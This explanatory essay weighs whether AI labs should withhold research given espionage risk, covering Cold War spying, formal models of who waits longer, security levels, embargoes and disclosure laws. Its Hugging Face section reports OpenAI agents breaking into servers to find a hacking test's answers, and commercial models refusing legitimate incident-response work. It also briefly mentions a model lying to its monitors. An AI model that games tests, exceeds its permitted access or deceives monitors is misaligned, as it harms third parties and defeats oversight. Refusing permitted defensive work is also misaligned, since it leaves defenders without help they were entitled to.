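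The published study found that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. If the East had been one third as productive as the West, it would have been only about 29 per cent as productive without its spies. The 2017 version gave a considerably smaller estimate, which is a reason to treat the exact number with caution. It also found a much bigger effect in electronics, where the West's lead in 1989 would have been 562 per cent without espionage instead of 416 per cent.

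East Germany's spying worked, but the country remained far behind the West. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items, as in the Soviet programme. That should worry a lab whose whole advantage rests on two or three methods, but it also suggests that a state gains little from much of what it collects.

Even good spies could be slow to deliver what was requested. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whom Glitz and Meyersson quote, writes that the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi in November 1986 for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The deliveries she describes began 18 months later, in May 1988, and the Stasi's records show that several only partly met the request.

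East Germany's own research suffered from its spying. Glitz and Meyersson found that sectors receiving more stolen information tended to apply for fewer patents, so espionage seems to have replaced some ordinary research. Part of this difference may come from using patents as the measure, since companies have good reason not to file patents on what they copied. Macrakis thought the damage was deeper and that the programme ultimately failed, because the secrecy spying required conflicted with the openness good science needed, and because East Germany spent money on stealing technology that it could have spent on inventing its own. Glitz and Meyersson agree that East German research suffered, but their productivity estimates indicate that the country still benefited overall.

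The study doesn't settle how much a lab protects by withholding a paper. It measures what informants' reports were worth to East Germany, some of which may have contained public material, but it has no comparable measure of what East German engineers learned from Western journals. Espionage helped most in sectors that were already close to the West German frontier. That is a warning for AI labs, because China's best AI companies are much closer to the American frontier than most of East German industry was to West Germany's.

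### The skill that documents leave out

Espionage achieved less than its volume suggests partly because of tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. An experienced engineer may know from the look of a part that a furnace is too hot, without being able to state a rule. A thief who copies the manuals doesn't get that judgement.

The Corson panel considered know-how more sensitive than scientific results. The National Academy of Sciences explained that people usually learn know-how by working beside someone who has it, and rarely pass it on effectively in writing or in a short conversation. The panel therefore worried less about Soviet scientists reading American papers than about foreign visitors spending months in a laboratory that was developing a manufacturing process.

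Microchips show how this limited the Soviet Union. Its engineers copied Intel's 8080A processor and kept most of the part number. Over about ten years, the country also acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment. According to the Pentagon, this cut the West's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6. To copy a more advanced chip, engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together, and then master the manufacturing steps. The Pentagon expected the growing complexity of chips and the need to master their manufacture to slow copying and widen the gap again. The Soviet Union was weak at turning a device into something factories could make reliably in large numbers, not at basic science.

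Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli made a broader version of this argument in their 2019 article *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. They argued that modern weapons have become so complex that copying one requires much of the skill and industry needed to develop it. Germany could follow Britain's advances in battleships fairly quickly before the First World War, but China has found it much harder to match American stealth fighters, despite extensive spying.

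### Does this protect AI code?

Tacit knowledge probably protects AI methods less well than it protected chips and jet engines. A factory with a stolen drawing of an engine part still needs the right alloy and people who can shape it. But a computer can run a stolen training program directly, and an exact copy includes many of the small choices that an engineer might never have thought to explain.

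Soviet radar hints that algorithms were easier to borrow than manufacturing skill even during the Cold War. What Soviet engineers took from the F-18 documents included its fast Fourier transform algorithms, which quickly separate a signal into its frequencies, and they built these into their own radar. The case is only suggestive because they still had to make the radar.

The need for tacit knowledge also hinders only people who lack it. Soviet chip-makers had little experience of the most advanced production, but engineers at DeepSeek and Alibaba already train large models. They know how a training run tends to go wrong and may need only the idea they are missing. AI tools can help with the rest by explaining unfamiliar code, as they did for the hackers who took apart a stolen drone kit.

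Theft still leaves some knowledge behind. A lab's code may depend on chips and internal software that the thief doesn't have, and an experienced researcher may know when to stop a training run that looks fine to everyone else. Glitz and Meyersson measured how much East Germany gained from spying, but nobody appears to have measured how much these obstacles slow down a thief in AI.

If using stolen technology takes a great deal of skill, that is a weak argument for withholding papers. A rival without the skill to use a lab's stolen code would have even more trouble using a ten-page description of the same method.

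## When does withholding delay defenders more than spies?

Withholding a result delays anyone who has no other way of getting it. If a foreign state can steal the result within months, while safety researchers and security teams must wait for someone to publish it, withholding may delay these defenders more than the spies. Researchers have studied this problem using a list of questions to ask about a publication and, in 2026, a mathematical model.

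### Who would get the knowledge anyway?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. Many critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and then publish. They reason that attackers may find the flaw anyway and that defenders can't fix what they don't know about. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their copy to show that a malicious group could easily do the same.

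Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether this reasoning suits AI research. They first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge even if nobody published it, and whether attackers who read it could absorb and use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

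They ask the same questions about defenders, and also whether a good defence exists and how hard it would be to spread. A software flaw usually has a fix, which can reach millions of computers automatically. AI misuse often exploits human habits instead. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice by phone, they relied on people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Nuclear engineering is an extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build better shelters against one.

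Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They counted only the effects on deliberate misuse, so a paper that harms security by this measure could still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

They also warned against judging a publication by its effect on the most capable attackers. A state may employ researchers who could do the work themselves, but many other attackers can't. Sceptics of withholding make this mistake when they assume that a result China can get is available to everyone.

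Another of their arguments is less useful for predicting how long a secret will last. They thought researchers should ignore the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and should ask what they would want the whole field to do. That is sensible advice for setting a common policy, as Breit's committee did in 1940. But if one lab stays silent alone, its competitors still publish, and their papers reveal its secret.

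The framework's three main ways for attackers to get unpublished knowledge are discovering it, sharing it among themselves, and reading it in someone else's paper. The list does not include stealing it from the lab.

### A model of two waits

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes theft in its mathematical model of a lab deciding whether to release the weights of an AI system it has built, which is useful for both attack and defence. If the lab keeps the weights and controls who can use the system, everyone else has to find a substitute good enough for their task. They might steal the weights, distill the system, buy access through an intermediary, build their own or download a foreign one.

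Commey compares sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, with distributed defenders, the many organisations and software maintainers who would use the model for protection. Each group has an acquisition rate, which measures how quickly it tends to find a substitute. He assumes that the rate stays constant, so a group that has searched for a year without success is no closer than when it started. If a group's rate is *r* per year, its average wait is 1/*r* years, and the chance that it has a substitute within *t* years is:

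**1 - e^(-rt)**

When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. Suppose theft has rate *x* and rediscovery has rate *y*. The chance that theft has not succeeded by time *t* is e^(-*xt*), and the chance that rediscovery has not succeeded is e^(-*yt*). The group still lacks a substitute only if both have failed, and the chance of that is e^(-*xt*) × e^(-*yt*) = e^(-(*x*+*y*)*t*). Every extra route, even a slow one, therefore shortens the expected wait.

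Commey's main result is that restricting access gives the adversary an advantage over the defenders exactly when the adversary's rate of gaining access is higher. Neither group would have a head start if the lab released the weights for everyone to use at once, but if the lab keeps them, the group with the higher rate can expect to have the capability for longer.

He measures this advantage in discounted years, because earlier access matters more. With a discount rate *d*, a group's expected access is *r*/(*d*(*r*+*d*)). This rises with *r*, so discounting changes the size of the advantage but not which group has it.

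Commey's baseline uses rates of 0.95 a year for the adversary and 0.70 for the defenders, which he chose for illustration and did not estimate from data. At these rates, the adversary waits an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute, and the defenders wait about 1.43 years. After one year, the adversary has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and the defenders have a 50 per cent chance. Immediate release would raise both figures to 100 per cent, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversary and 50 for the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, the defenders gain more from release.

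Under these rates, the adversary has a modest advantage. Commey's discount rate is 0.35, which makes access a year from now worth about 30 per cent less than access today. The adversary can then expect 2.09 discounted years of access and the defenders 1.90, a difference of about two months. The defenders also have a 42 per cent chance of finding a substitute first.

### How security changes the comparison

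Commey gives the adversary a single overall rate. To see how a lab's security affects it, suppose that theft accounts for 0.50 of the 0.95, distillation for 0.25 and rediscovery for 0.20. This split is invented, like the total. Now suppose better security cuts the theft rate to 0.10 and nothing else changes.

| | Adversary, weak security | Adversary, better security | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
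| **Rate per year** | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| **Average wait** | 1.05 years | 1.82 years | 1.43 years |
| **Chance of a substitute within a year** | 61% | 42% | 50% |
| **What release would add** | 39 points | 58 points | 50 points |

Withholding publication delays defenders more than spies when lab security is weak, as sceptics argue, but it delays spies more when security is better. The switch happens at a theft rate of 0.25 a year, or an average of four years before a successful theft. The same decision to withhold can therefore hurt defenders at one lab and protect them at another, and withholding becomes more valuable as a lab improves its security.

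This works only if theft accounts for a large part of the adversary's overall rate of acquisition. DeepSeek matched and published o1's method in 130 days. With a rediscovery rate of 0.20 a year, there would be only a 7 per cent chance of anyone doing so that quickly, and the rate would have to be about 1.95 for a 50 per cent chance. If the adversary's rediscovery rate were 1.95, cutting the theft rate from 0.50 to 0.10 would lower its chance of having a substitute within a year only from 93 to 90 per cent.

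Defenders can also get a withheld method when another company rediscovers and publishes it. Academics and safety researchers learned o1's method from DeepSeek's paper on the same day as everyone else. If DeepSeek hadn't published, its discovery would still have helped China, but defenders would have kept waiting. Published rediscoveries therefore increase the rate at which both defenders and the adversary learn secret methods, while theft by a spy agency increases only the adversary's rate.

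### From weights to papers

The calculation of how long spies and honest readers must wait applies to an unpublished training method as well as to a model's weights, since each group may have several ways of getting either one. But the inputs would be different.

Distillation doesn't reveal a training method, so the example should exclude its rate of 0.25 when the adversary wants the method. That leaves the adversary's rate at 0.70, equal to the defenders'. If the lab then cut the theft rate to 0.10, the adversary's chance of having the method within a year would fall to 26 per cent. The defenders' rate would probably be lower too, because downloading a foreign model doesn't reveal a training method either. The mathematical model alone can't determine which group would be ahead.

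Papers also take longer to use than weights. In Commey's baseline, defenders and adversaries can both use released weights immediately. He also tests delays of up to nine months between release and effective use. In that test, immediate release with safeguards beat giving selected defenders a head start only when defenders in general could put the weights to use sooner than adversaries could. A paper about cheaper training would probably not meet this condition, because Alibaba could try the method on a large model long before a university could afford to. A paper on detecting deception in small models might meet it.

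Different kinds of release help different attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe thought a strong scientific insight would be especially useful to highly capable groups that had come close to discovering it themselves. Code helps less capable groups, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model. Publishing a training method therefore helps ordinary criminals less than releasing weights does, but more of the benefit may go to well-equipped companies in a rival state.

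Commey also treats access as all or nothing. That is roughly right for weights, because a thief either has the file or doesn't. But a method can leak in pieces, as o1's did when OpenAI staff dropped hints about it. A Chinese lab that already had half the idea would gain less from a published paper than Commey's model implies, while a safety researcher who had never heard the hints would learn the whole method from it.

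### A state that already has a substitute

Commey separately considers a state that already has an adequate substitute, whether stolen, built or downloaded. Restricting the lab's model then doesn't change the state's capability, but it still keeps the model from defenders. Releasing the weights with safeguards is the better choice if the yearly benefit exceeds the discount rate multiplied by any one-time loss from release. The yearly benefit is the harm defenders prevent, plus other benefits of access, minus additional misuse by everyone else. At a discount rate of 0.35, a one-time loss of 100 would require a yearly benefit above 35.

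This is close to the sceptics' argument about papers, but they must show that the state would be equally capable whether or not the lab publishes. Well-placed spies alone don't ensure this, as the Soviet use of the Smyth Report suggests.

The formula counts harm by low-skill attackers as additional misuse, but it omits harm by a second state that had no substitute until the lab released one.

### Why unequal delay does not settle the matter

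A higher adversary rate is therefore not enough to justify release. In one of Commey's counterexamples to simple conclusions from his own model, the adversary's rate is 0.2 and the defenders' is 1.5. Release then adds about 82 percentage points to the adversary's chance of having the capability within a year but only 22 to the defenders', because most defenders would have found a substitute anyway. Britain's AI Security Institute may be in a similar position to these defenders, since it can test some American models before release and so loses little when a lab restricts them.

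In another counterexample, release helps the adversary more even though restriction delays the defenders more. The adversary finds a substitute faster, at a rate of 2 a year against the defenders' 0.5, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence. Multiplying usefulness by the chance that each group would still lack a substitute after a year gives 0.68 for the adversary and 0.61 for the defenders.

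Commey's baseline has a milder version of this problem, because he sets the model's usefulness at 1.10 for the adversary and 0.95 for the defenders. After one year, release adds 0.47 for the defenders and 0.43 for the adversary. Before about seven months, however, it adds more for the adversary, because few adversaries have had time to find a substitute and each gains more from the model than a defender does. So whether release helps defenders more can depend on how soon the lab expects the capability to matter.

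Low-skill attackers weaken the case for release more. They can't steal from a lab or build their own model, so their acquisition rate is close to zero and release gives them almost the full benefit. Suppose the capability is equally useful to everyone, and a unit of it does as much harm in the adversary's hands as it prevents in the defenders'. Under the baseline rates, release gives defenders a net advantage of about 0.11 units after a year, but it gives low-skill attackers nearly a whole unit. Release then makes things worse if a unit does more than about a ninth as much harm in low-skill attackers' hands as in the adversary's.

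Release is also permanent, because a lab can't get the copies back, whereas a model it restricts now can still be released next year. Commey represents this as a one-time cost, which he sets above zero for open weights and at zero for controlled access in his baseline. A published paper can't be taken back either. But while a lab waits, defenders may suffer attacks that they could have stopped.

### What the simulation shows

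Commey put these considerations into a computer model that compares four policies. A lab can keep its AI model behind its own controls, give it to selected defenders before releasing it to everyone, release the weights immediately with safeguards, or release them with minimal restrictions. He calculated a welfare score for each policy, first with his baseline values and then with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the acquisition rates, the amount of low-skill misuse and the welfare loss from irreversible release.

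| Policy | Score with baseline values | Share of combinations where it scored best |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected defenders first, then everyone** | -1.067 | 31.3% |
| **Immediate release with safeguards** | -1.112 | 43.6% |
| **Controlled access** | -1.459 | 18.3% |
| **Immediate release with minimal restrictions** | -1.955 | 6.8% |

In the baseline case, the adversary acquires faster than the defenders, yet immediate release still isn't the best policy, so the acquisition rates alone don't determine when to release. The best policy in the model is to give selected defenders the weights 1.72 years before everyone else. Commey cautions against treating that length as a recommendation, because he capped it at two years and the result came out near the cap.

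The acquisition rates affect the results less than some other inputs, such as the level of low-skill misuse. Controlled access was best in 25.3 per cent of combinations when the adversary's rate relative to the defenders' was in the slowest quarter of its range, and in 12.9 per cent when it was in the fastest. The share rose from 2.5 per cent in the lowest quarter of the range for low-skill misuse to 38.2 per cent in the highest.

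The share of combinations in which each policy was best doesn't measure how likely that policy is to be right, because it depends on the ranges Commey chose for his inputs. When he narrowed every range, controlled access was best in 7.7 per cent of combinations, and when he widened them it was best in 32.3 per cent. The figure of 43.6 per cent for safeguarded release also depends on the ranges, and with the wider ones that policy barely led, at 33.4 per cent.

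A head start for selected defenders also usually fails if they are slow. In Commey's example, the adversary takes three months on average to find a substitute, while defenders take two years on average to deploy protection. A one-year head start then has only an 11 per cent chance of working, and an unlimited one would raise that only to 11.1 per cent. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formal model and makes a more favourable case for early access. It argues that defenders' welfare depends on how far ahead of attackers they are, not on how capable both sides have become. Giving both sides the same model can therefore leave defenders no better off, so it matters who gets it first. Commey adds the possibility that the adversary finds a substitute while defenders are still preparing, which is the main danger at a lab with weak security.

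### The missing measurements

Whether withholding delays defenders more than spies depends on rates that nobody has measured. Commey lists six missing quantities that his model needs, including how long sophisticated adversaries and defenders each take to get a substitute, how quickly access turns into working protection, and how much harm comes from people who could attack only after a public release. Withholding makes some of these harder to learn, since a lab that doesn't know whether anyone has stolen its method can't say how long the theft took.

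The nearest available measurement is of how far models with downloadable weights lag behind closed ones. Commey reports that the AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best downloadable models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The baseline wait of 1.43 years for defenders looks long by comparison. But a small organisation may still be unable to run a downloadable model that scores well on a test. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, but Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised AI chips, which a state could easily obtain but a small hospital could not.

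Commey also makes the weak assumption that the time each group takes is unrelated to the other's. A foreign company that releases an AI model supplies attackers and defenders together. This shortens the time that only one side has the capability, so the head starts he calculates may be too long. His assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful for papers, because spies may need months to discover that a new method exists and then get it quickly once they know whom to approach.

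### Defenders refused help at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shows one way defenders can end up slower than attackers. OpenAI's agents attacked its servers from 9 to 13 July and left the security team with more than 17,000 recorded events to sort through. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried to analyse them with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked requests containing real attack commands and malicious code.

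The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The team switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and ran it on its own computers, which kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data from leaving the company. With AI's help, the team did in hours what would usually have taken days.

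Commey uses the case as an example of provider controls that hindered a defender but not the attacker. The defenders' models refused to help, while the attacking models worked with few restrictions. The attackers were OpenAI models that broke in to look for the answers to a hacking test they were taking, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, and the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

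One incident can't show how often safeguards block legitimate security work, and no one compared the commercial models with GLM-5.2 under the same conditions. Hugging Face said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised defenders to keep a suitable model ready on their own machines. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through a programme for trusted security teams, so a lab can also help a particular defender without a public release.

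The case also gives some reason to doubt that substitutes mainly help adversaries. In September, American agencies accused Z.AI of distilling American models. An American company used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack by another American company's AI, so if distillation helped Z.AI build the model, it also helped that investigation.

Hugging Face's difficulty had little to do with unpublished research. The team needed immediate access to a capable model that would examine malicious code, whereas papers might help defenders build such models over the following months. The incident is evidence about access to models, and only indirect evidence about what defenders lose when a lab stops publishing.

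## What can a poorly secured lab do besides publish or stay silent?

A lab that can't yet protect a result can publish part of it, publish it later, show it to a few trusted people, or hold it back while improving security. The argument for holding back is that the lab can still publish later, but can't take back a paper once it's out. If the lab's defences are likely to improve, withholding the result may keep it secret until the lab can guard it properly.

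Theft is as permanent as publication, though. If a spy copies the method before the new defences are ready, those defences will protect something a rival already has, and the lab may never find out. So the argument depends on how long the secret would last anyway and how soon the lab can improve its security.

### How long better security takes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an insight's shelf life as the time until a better technique replaces it or somebody else finds it. They think some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others could stay valuable for years. They also think most labs could quickly implement the first two of the paper's five security levels and could start on the third now.

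Reaching SL5, the top security level, takes years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for the non-profit SL5 Task Force, is a first draft of what a lab would need to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. A lab that had prepared could then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

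The draft concentrates on work that labs must start now because they can't add it at short notice. They have to construct buildings that meet much of the US government's standard for rooms holding classified information, including shielding against stray electronic signals. They also have to persuade chip makers to add security features while the chips are still being designed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to keep other software out of their memory. Commercial chip makers also don't plan for attackers who can physically handle the hardware. Vetting staff takes time too, and Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can do it well enough without government help.

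In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo says he thinks companies won't do all this by themselves, because a lab suffers only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its models, and a lab that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't will fall behind them. He proposes a two-to-three-year programme, led by the White House, covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared security services. Government hackers would attack the labs' systems every quarter to find weaknesses. The government would also build small secure data centres as prototypes, then full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars.

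Like the Task Force, Nevo wants labs to have the option of adopting SL5, so that they don't have to begin years of construction when a model becomes dangerous. He doesn't ask them to adopt it immediately. But Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (War on the Rocks), points out that secure facilities take years to build while models improve within months. Much of what a lab knows today may be out of date before a new facility opens.

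The table gives a rough estimate of the chance that no rival has a given method when better defences are ready. It is based on the rates from the model of who waits longest. Spies are assumed to steal the method from a badly secured lab at a rate of 0.50 a year, and rivals to independently find a difficult method at 0.20 a year and an easy one at 2.0.

| | Basic measures, ready in six months | SL5, ready in two years |
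|---|---|---|
| **Difficult method** | 70% | 25% |
| **Easy method** | 29% | Under 1% |

The rates are invented, but the timing argument is much stronger when a method is difficult and security will improve soon than when the method is easy and the improvement is distant. A lab also shouldn't wait for SL5 before taking basic security measures. If these cut the theft rate to 0.10 after six months, the difficult method's chance of lasting two years rises from 25 to 45 per cent.

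A lab that reaches SL5 in 2029 will mainly use it to protect what it discovers from then on. Publishing everything it found in 2026 would help rivals keep up in the meantime, which is a reason to withhold those findings, but it wouldn't reveal the later discoveries.

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. Withholding publication probably works the same way, and a lab that does so wastes the delay unless it also improves its security.

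### Secret research and secret defences

Some critics think secrecy makes labs less secure, because outsiders can't criticise weaknesses they can't see. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for more than a year, which spared it questions about its security. Employees who notice a problem may also be afraid to speak. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind staff in London were frustrated by legally binding limits on what they could say publicly. If such limits cover security, they could keep weaknesses hidden for longer.

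People who make this argument often appeal to a principle from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six rules for military ciphers, the best known of which is that a cipher shouldn't depend on keeping its method secret. The enemy may capture the machine or the manual, so messages should stay safe as long as the enemy doesn't have the key. An army can change a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a whole cipher system takes much longer. Modern encryption works this way, and anyone can look up the method that protects a bank's website.

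An opposite piece of wartime folk wisdom holds that "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, asked how disclosure could both help and harm security. For an AI lab, much of the answer depends on whether it is disclosing its defences or the secrets they protect.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies to a lab's defences, so the lab should assume that spies know its security rules, if only because former employees do. Google's software for recognising confidential documents was a poor defence against insiders because any employee who knew how it worked could have got past it the way Linwei Ding did.

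A training method is more like a secret message than the cipher that encrypts it. Publishing the method protects nothing, because the method itself is what the rival wants. A lab also can't replace a leaked method the way an army replaces a leaked key.

In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the isolated computers that hold a model's weights. This would protect the weights much better than a short document. If the weights fill one terabyte and the limit is one megabit per second, copying them out would take about 93 days, even for a spy who knew exactly how the limit worked. A 100-kilobyte document explaining how the lab trained the model would get through the same connection in less than a second.

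The critics are therefore right that labs should let outsiders examine their defences, but publishing more research wouldn't let them do so. A paper on how OpenAI trained GPT-4 wouldn't have shown how many employees could open the company's code repository. A lab could keep all its methods secret and still invite outsiders to test its network.

Kerckhoffs said that an army should choose a cipher that would survive exposure, not that it must publish the cipher. Some details of a lab's security are worth hiding, such as unfixed flaws and the names of staff who hold encryption keys, but labs can discuss the general design fairly safely. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security for contributing to the standard, which is public, though contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

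### Publishing only the safety results

Between full publication and full silence, a lab has at least four other policies. They differ in whom they keep waiting.

| Policy | Who gets the research | Who still waits | What a spy still has to steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish safety results only** | Anyone, for the safety results | Academics and competitors who want the capability methods | The capability methods |
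| **Publish after six months** | Everyone, eventually | Everyone without another route, for six months | Everything, until the six months are over |
| **Share with vetted researchers** | The people and institutes the lab chooses | Everyone else | Everything, but from more places |
| **Publish security practices only** | Nobody | Everyone | Everything, with a better idea of the defences |

The first policy would be the best answer to the sceptics if a lab could carry it out cleanly. Safety researchers would get what they need, and a rival state would still have to steal the methods that make models more capable.

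But the same result often advances both safety and capabilities. RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is one example. Researchers published the central technique in 2017 as a way to make AI systems pursue goals that people find hard to specify. It later helped turn language models into useful chatbots. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit it with improving both usability and alignment, meaning how closely a model follows its developers' intentions. A lab with a rule to publish safety work and withhold capability work could have justified either publishing RLHF or withholding it.

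Findings about what a model does are usually easier to separate from a lab's secrets than methods for changing the model. A competitor learns little about how to train a better model from a report that a model lied to its monitors. Some findings are still hard to separate, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

### Publishing later

Google DeepMind has tried delaying publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder to publish research, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to the report, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer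 papers for general use now."

Google DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times the company had also held back work showing weaknesses in its own models and in OpenAI's. Safety researchers would want this work, and much of it would be of little use to a spy. Google DeepMind replied that under the rules, researchers learned early which work they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year, according to the joshuaberkowitz.us blog post *Shifting Tides*.

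The scientists described these rules as a response to competition, not espionage. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a follow-up to Swire's paper, treats the two motives separately. A six-month embargo can make sense for competitive reasons even if it doesn't stop spies, because six months is a long time in the chatbot market.

In September 2026, Google also withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and gave access to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That decision doesn't settle whether Google will publish how it trained the model.

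An embargo delays spies and honest readers by surprisingly similar amounts. If a rival's combined rate of theft and rediscovery is *r* a year and the embargo lasts *t* years, the rival's average delay is:

**(1 - e^(-rt))/r**

For the difficult method at a badly secured lab, *r* is 0.70. A six-month embargo would delay the rival by about five months on average, because the rival has only a 30 per cent chance of getting the method before the embargo ends. A reader with no other way to get the method would wait the full six months. If the lab never published, the rival would wait about 17 months on average, and that reader might never get the method. Compared with never publishing, the embargo shortens the rival's delay by about a year but ensures that honest readers eventually get the method.

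These figures depend heavily on how often theft succeeds. With a theft rate of 2.0 a year instead of 0.50, the same embargo would delay the rival by less than four months.

A more practical objection is that no single embargo period suits every insight. A six-month embargo starting at o1's release would have outlasted the secret, since DeepSeek needed only 130 days. Six months would be far too short for a method that nobody else would find for three years. A lab could instead review each paper and release it as soon as a competitor publishes something equivalent. Honest readers would then gain the lab's evidence and explanation, and the rival would gain little it couldn't already read.

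### Sharing with people the lab trusts

A lab can share research with vetted safety researchers and allied governments without publishing it. Gregory Breit's committee did this with fission papers in 1940, and Anthropic and OpenAI now do something similar with the evaluators working inside them. Vetted sharing delays access for academics without the right connections, small companies, and countries that have no agreement with the lab.

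Sharing also gives spies more targets. A few extra people add little risk, but an institute that stores the research on its own network adds another system to break into.

Sharing a method adds less risk when the lab's own security is weak, because the method was already more likely to be stolen. Suppose a lab shares a method with five institutes that each have a 10 per cent yearly chance of a network breach, and that breaches are independent. If the lab's own chance is also 10 per cent, sharing raises the chance that at least one network exposes the method from 10 to 47 per cent. If the lab's own chance is 50 per cent, sharing raises it from 50 to 70 per cent.

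A poorly secured lab therefore has a better security case for sharing with trusted researchers than a well-secured one does. As its defences improve, it should be more careful about where copies of its work go. It can avoid putting copies on other networks by having outsiders work on its own computers, as Anthropic does with METR.

### Disclosing how the lab protects its secrets

A lab can also publish its security practices without publishing the research they protect. This doesn't help academics or safety researchers who want the research, but it lets customers, governments and other labs judge whether withholding the research is likely to keep it from spies.

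Spies can read the disclosure too. When Anthropic said in 2025 that its new standard didn't cover state operations aimed specifically at the company, it told foreign services where its protection might end, though a leading service probably suspected this already. A badly secured lab risks more by disclosing than a well-secured one, since its defences may partly depend on attackers not knowing how weak they are. It could show the weaknesses to an auditor first and publish a description after fixing them.

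Two American states require some disclosure. California's SB 53 (2025) applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering, but it doesn't have to cover how they protect training methods.

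A company may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must generally explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. But stealing a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A company would therefore probably not have to report a spy who copied the weights or a training method for a foreign laboratory.

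An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to have cybersecurity protections before training a large model. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and legislators left that requirement out of SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A California State Assembly analysis records that they also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those causing actual harm.

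The threshold of 10^26 operations may also leave out important models, including most of the Claude models released in 2026 if the law counts operations as Kaplan did. A company's published framework doesn't have to cover models below the threshold, even though their weights and methods could be well worth stealing.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill (New York State Assembly, 2026) closely follows California's law, with the same size thresholds and similar permission to redact. It requires companies to describe "in detail" how they secure unreleased weights, and to report incidents within 72 hours. As in California, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. An earlier version of the act did not have that condition, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

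Under both laws, the public may learn little about security. A lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* expected companies to redact their frameworks more heavily than their reports on individual models, because the frameworks deal more with risk and cybersecurity.

Dario Amodei proposed a federal law requiring labs to disclose their safety tests and precautions. Arnold responded that disclosure rules can't stop espionage, however well legislators write them. He has written books about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, so he isn't hostile to openness in general. But he compares the labs to private nuclear facilities and thinks no company can be expected to defend itself against a determined state.

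He is right that a published framework doesn't keep anyone out of a network. It might still lead a lab to improve its security, because customers and legislators can compare the lab with others, and both states forbid materially false statements about how a company follows its framework. That pressure is likely to be weak while companies can redact the details and leave research secrets out of their frameworks.

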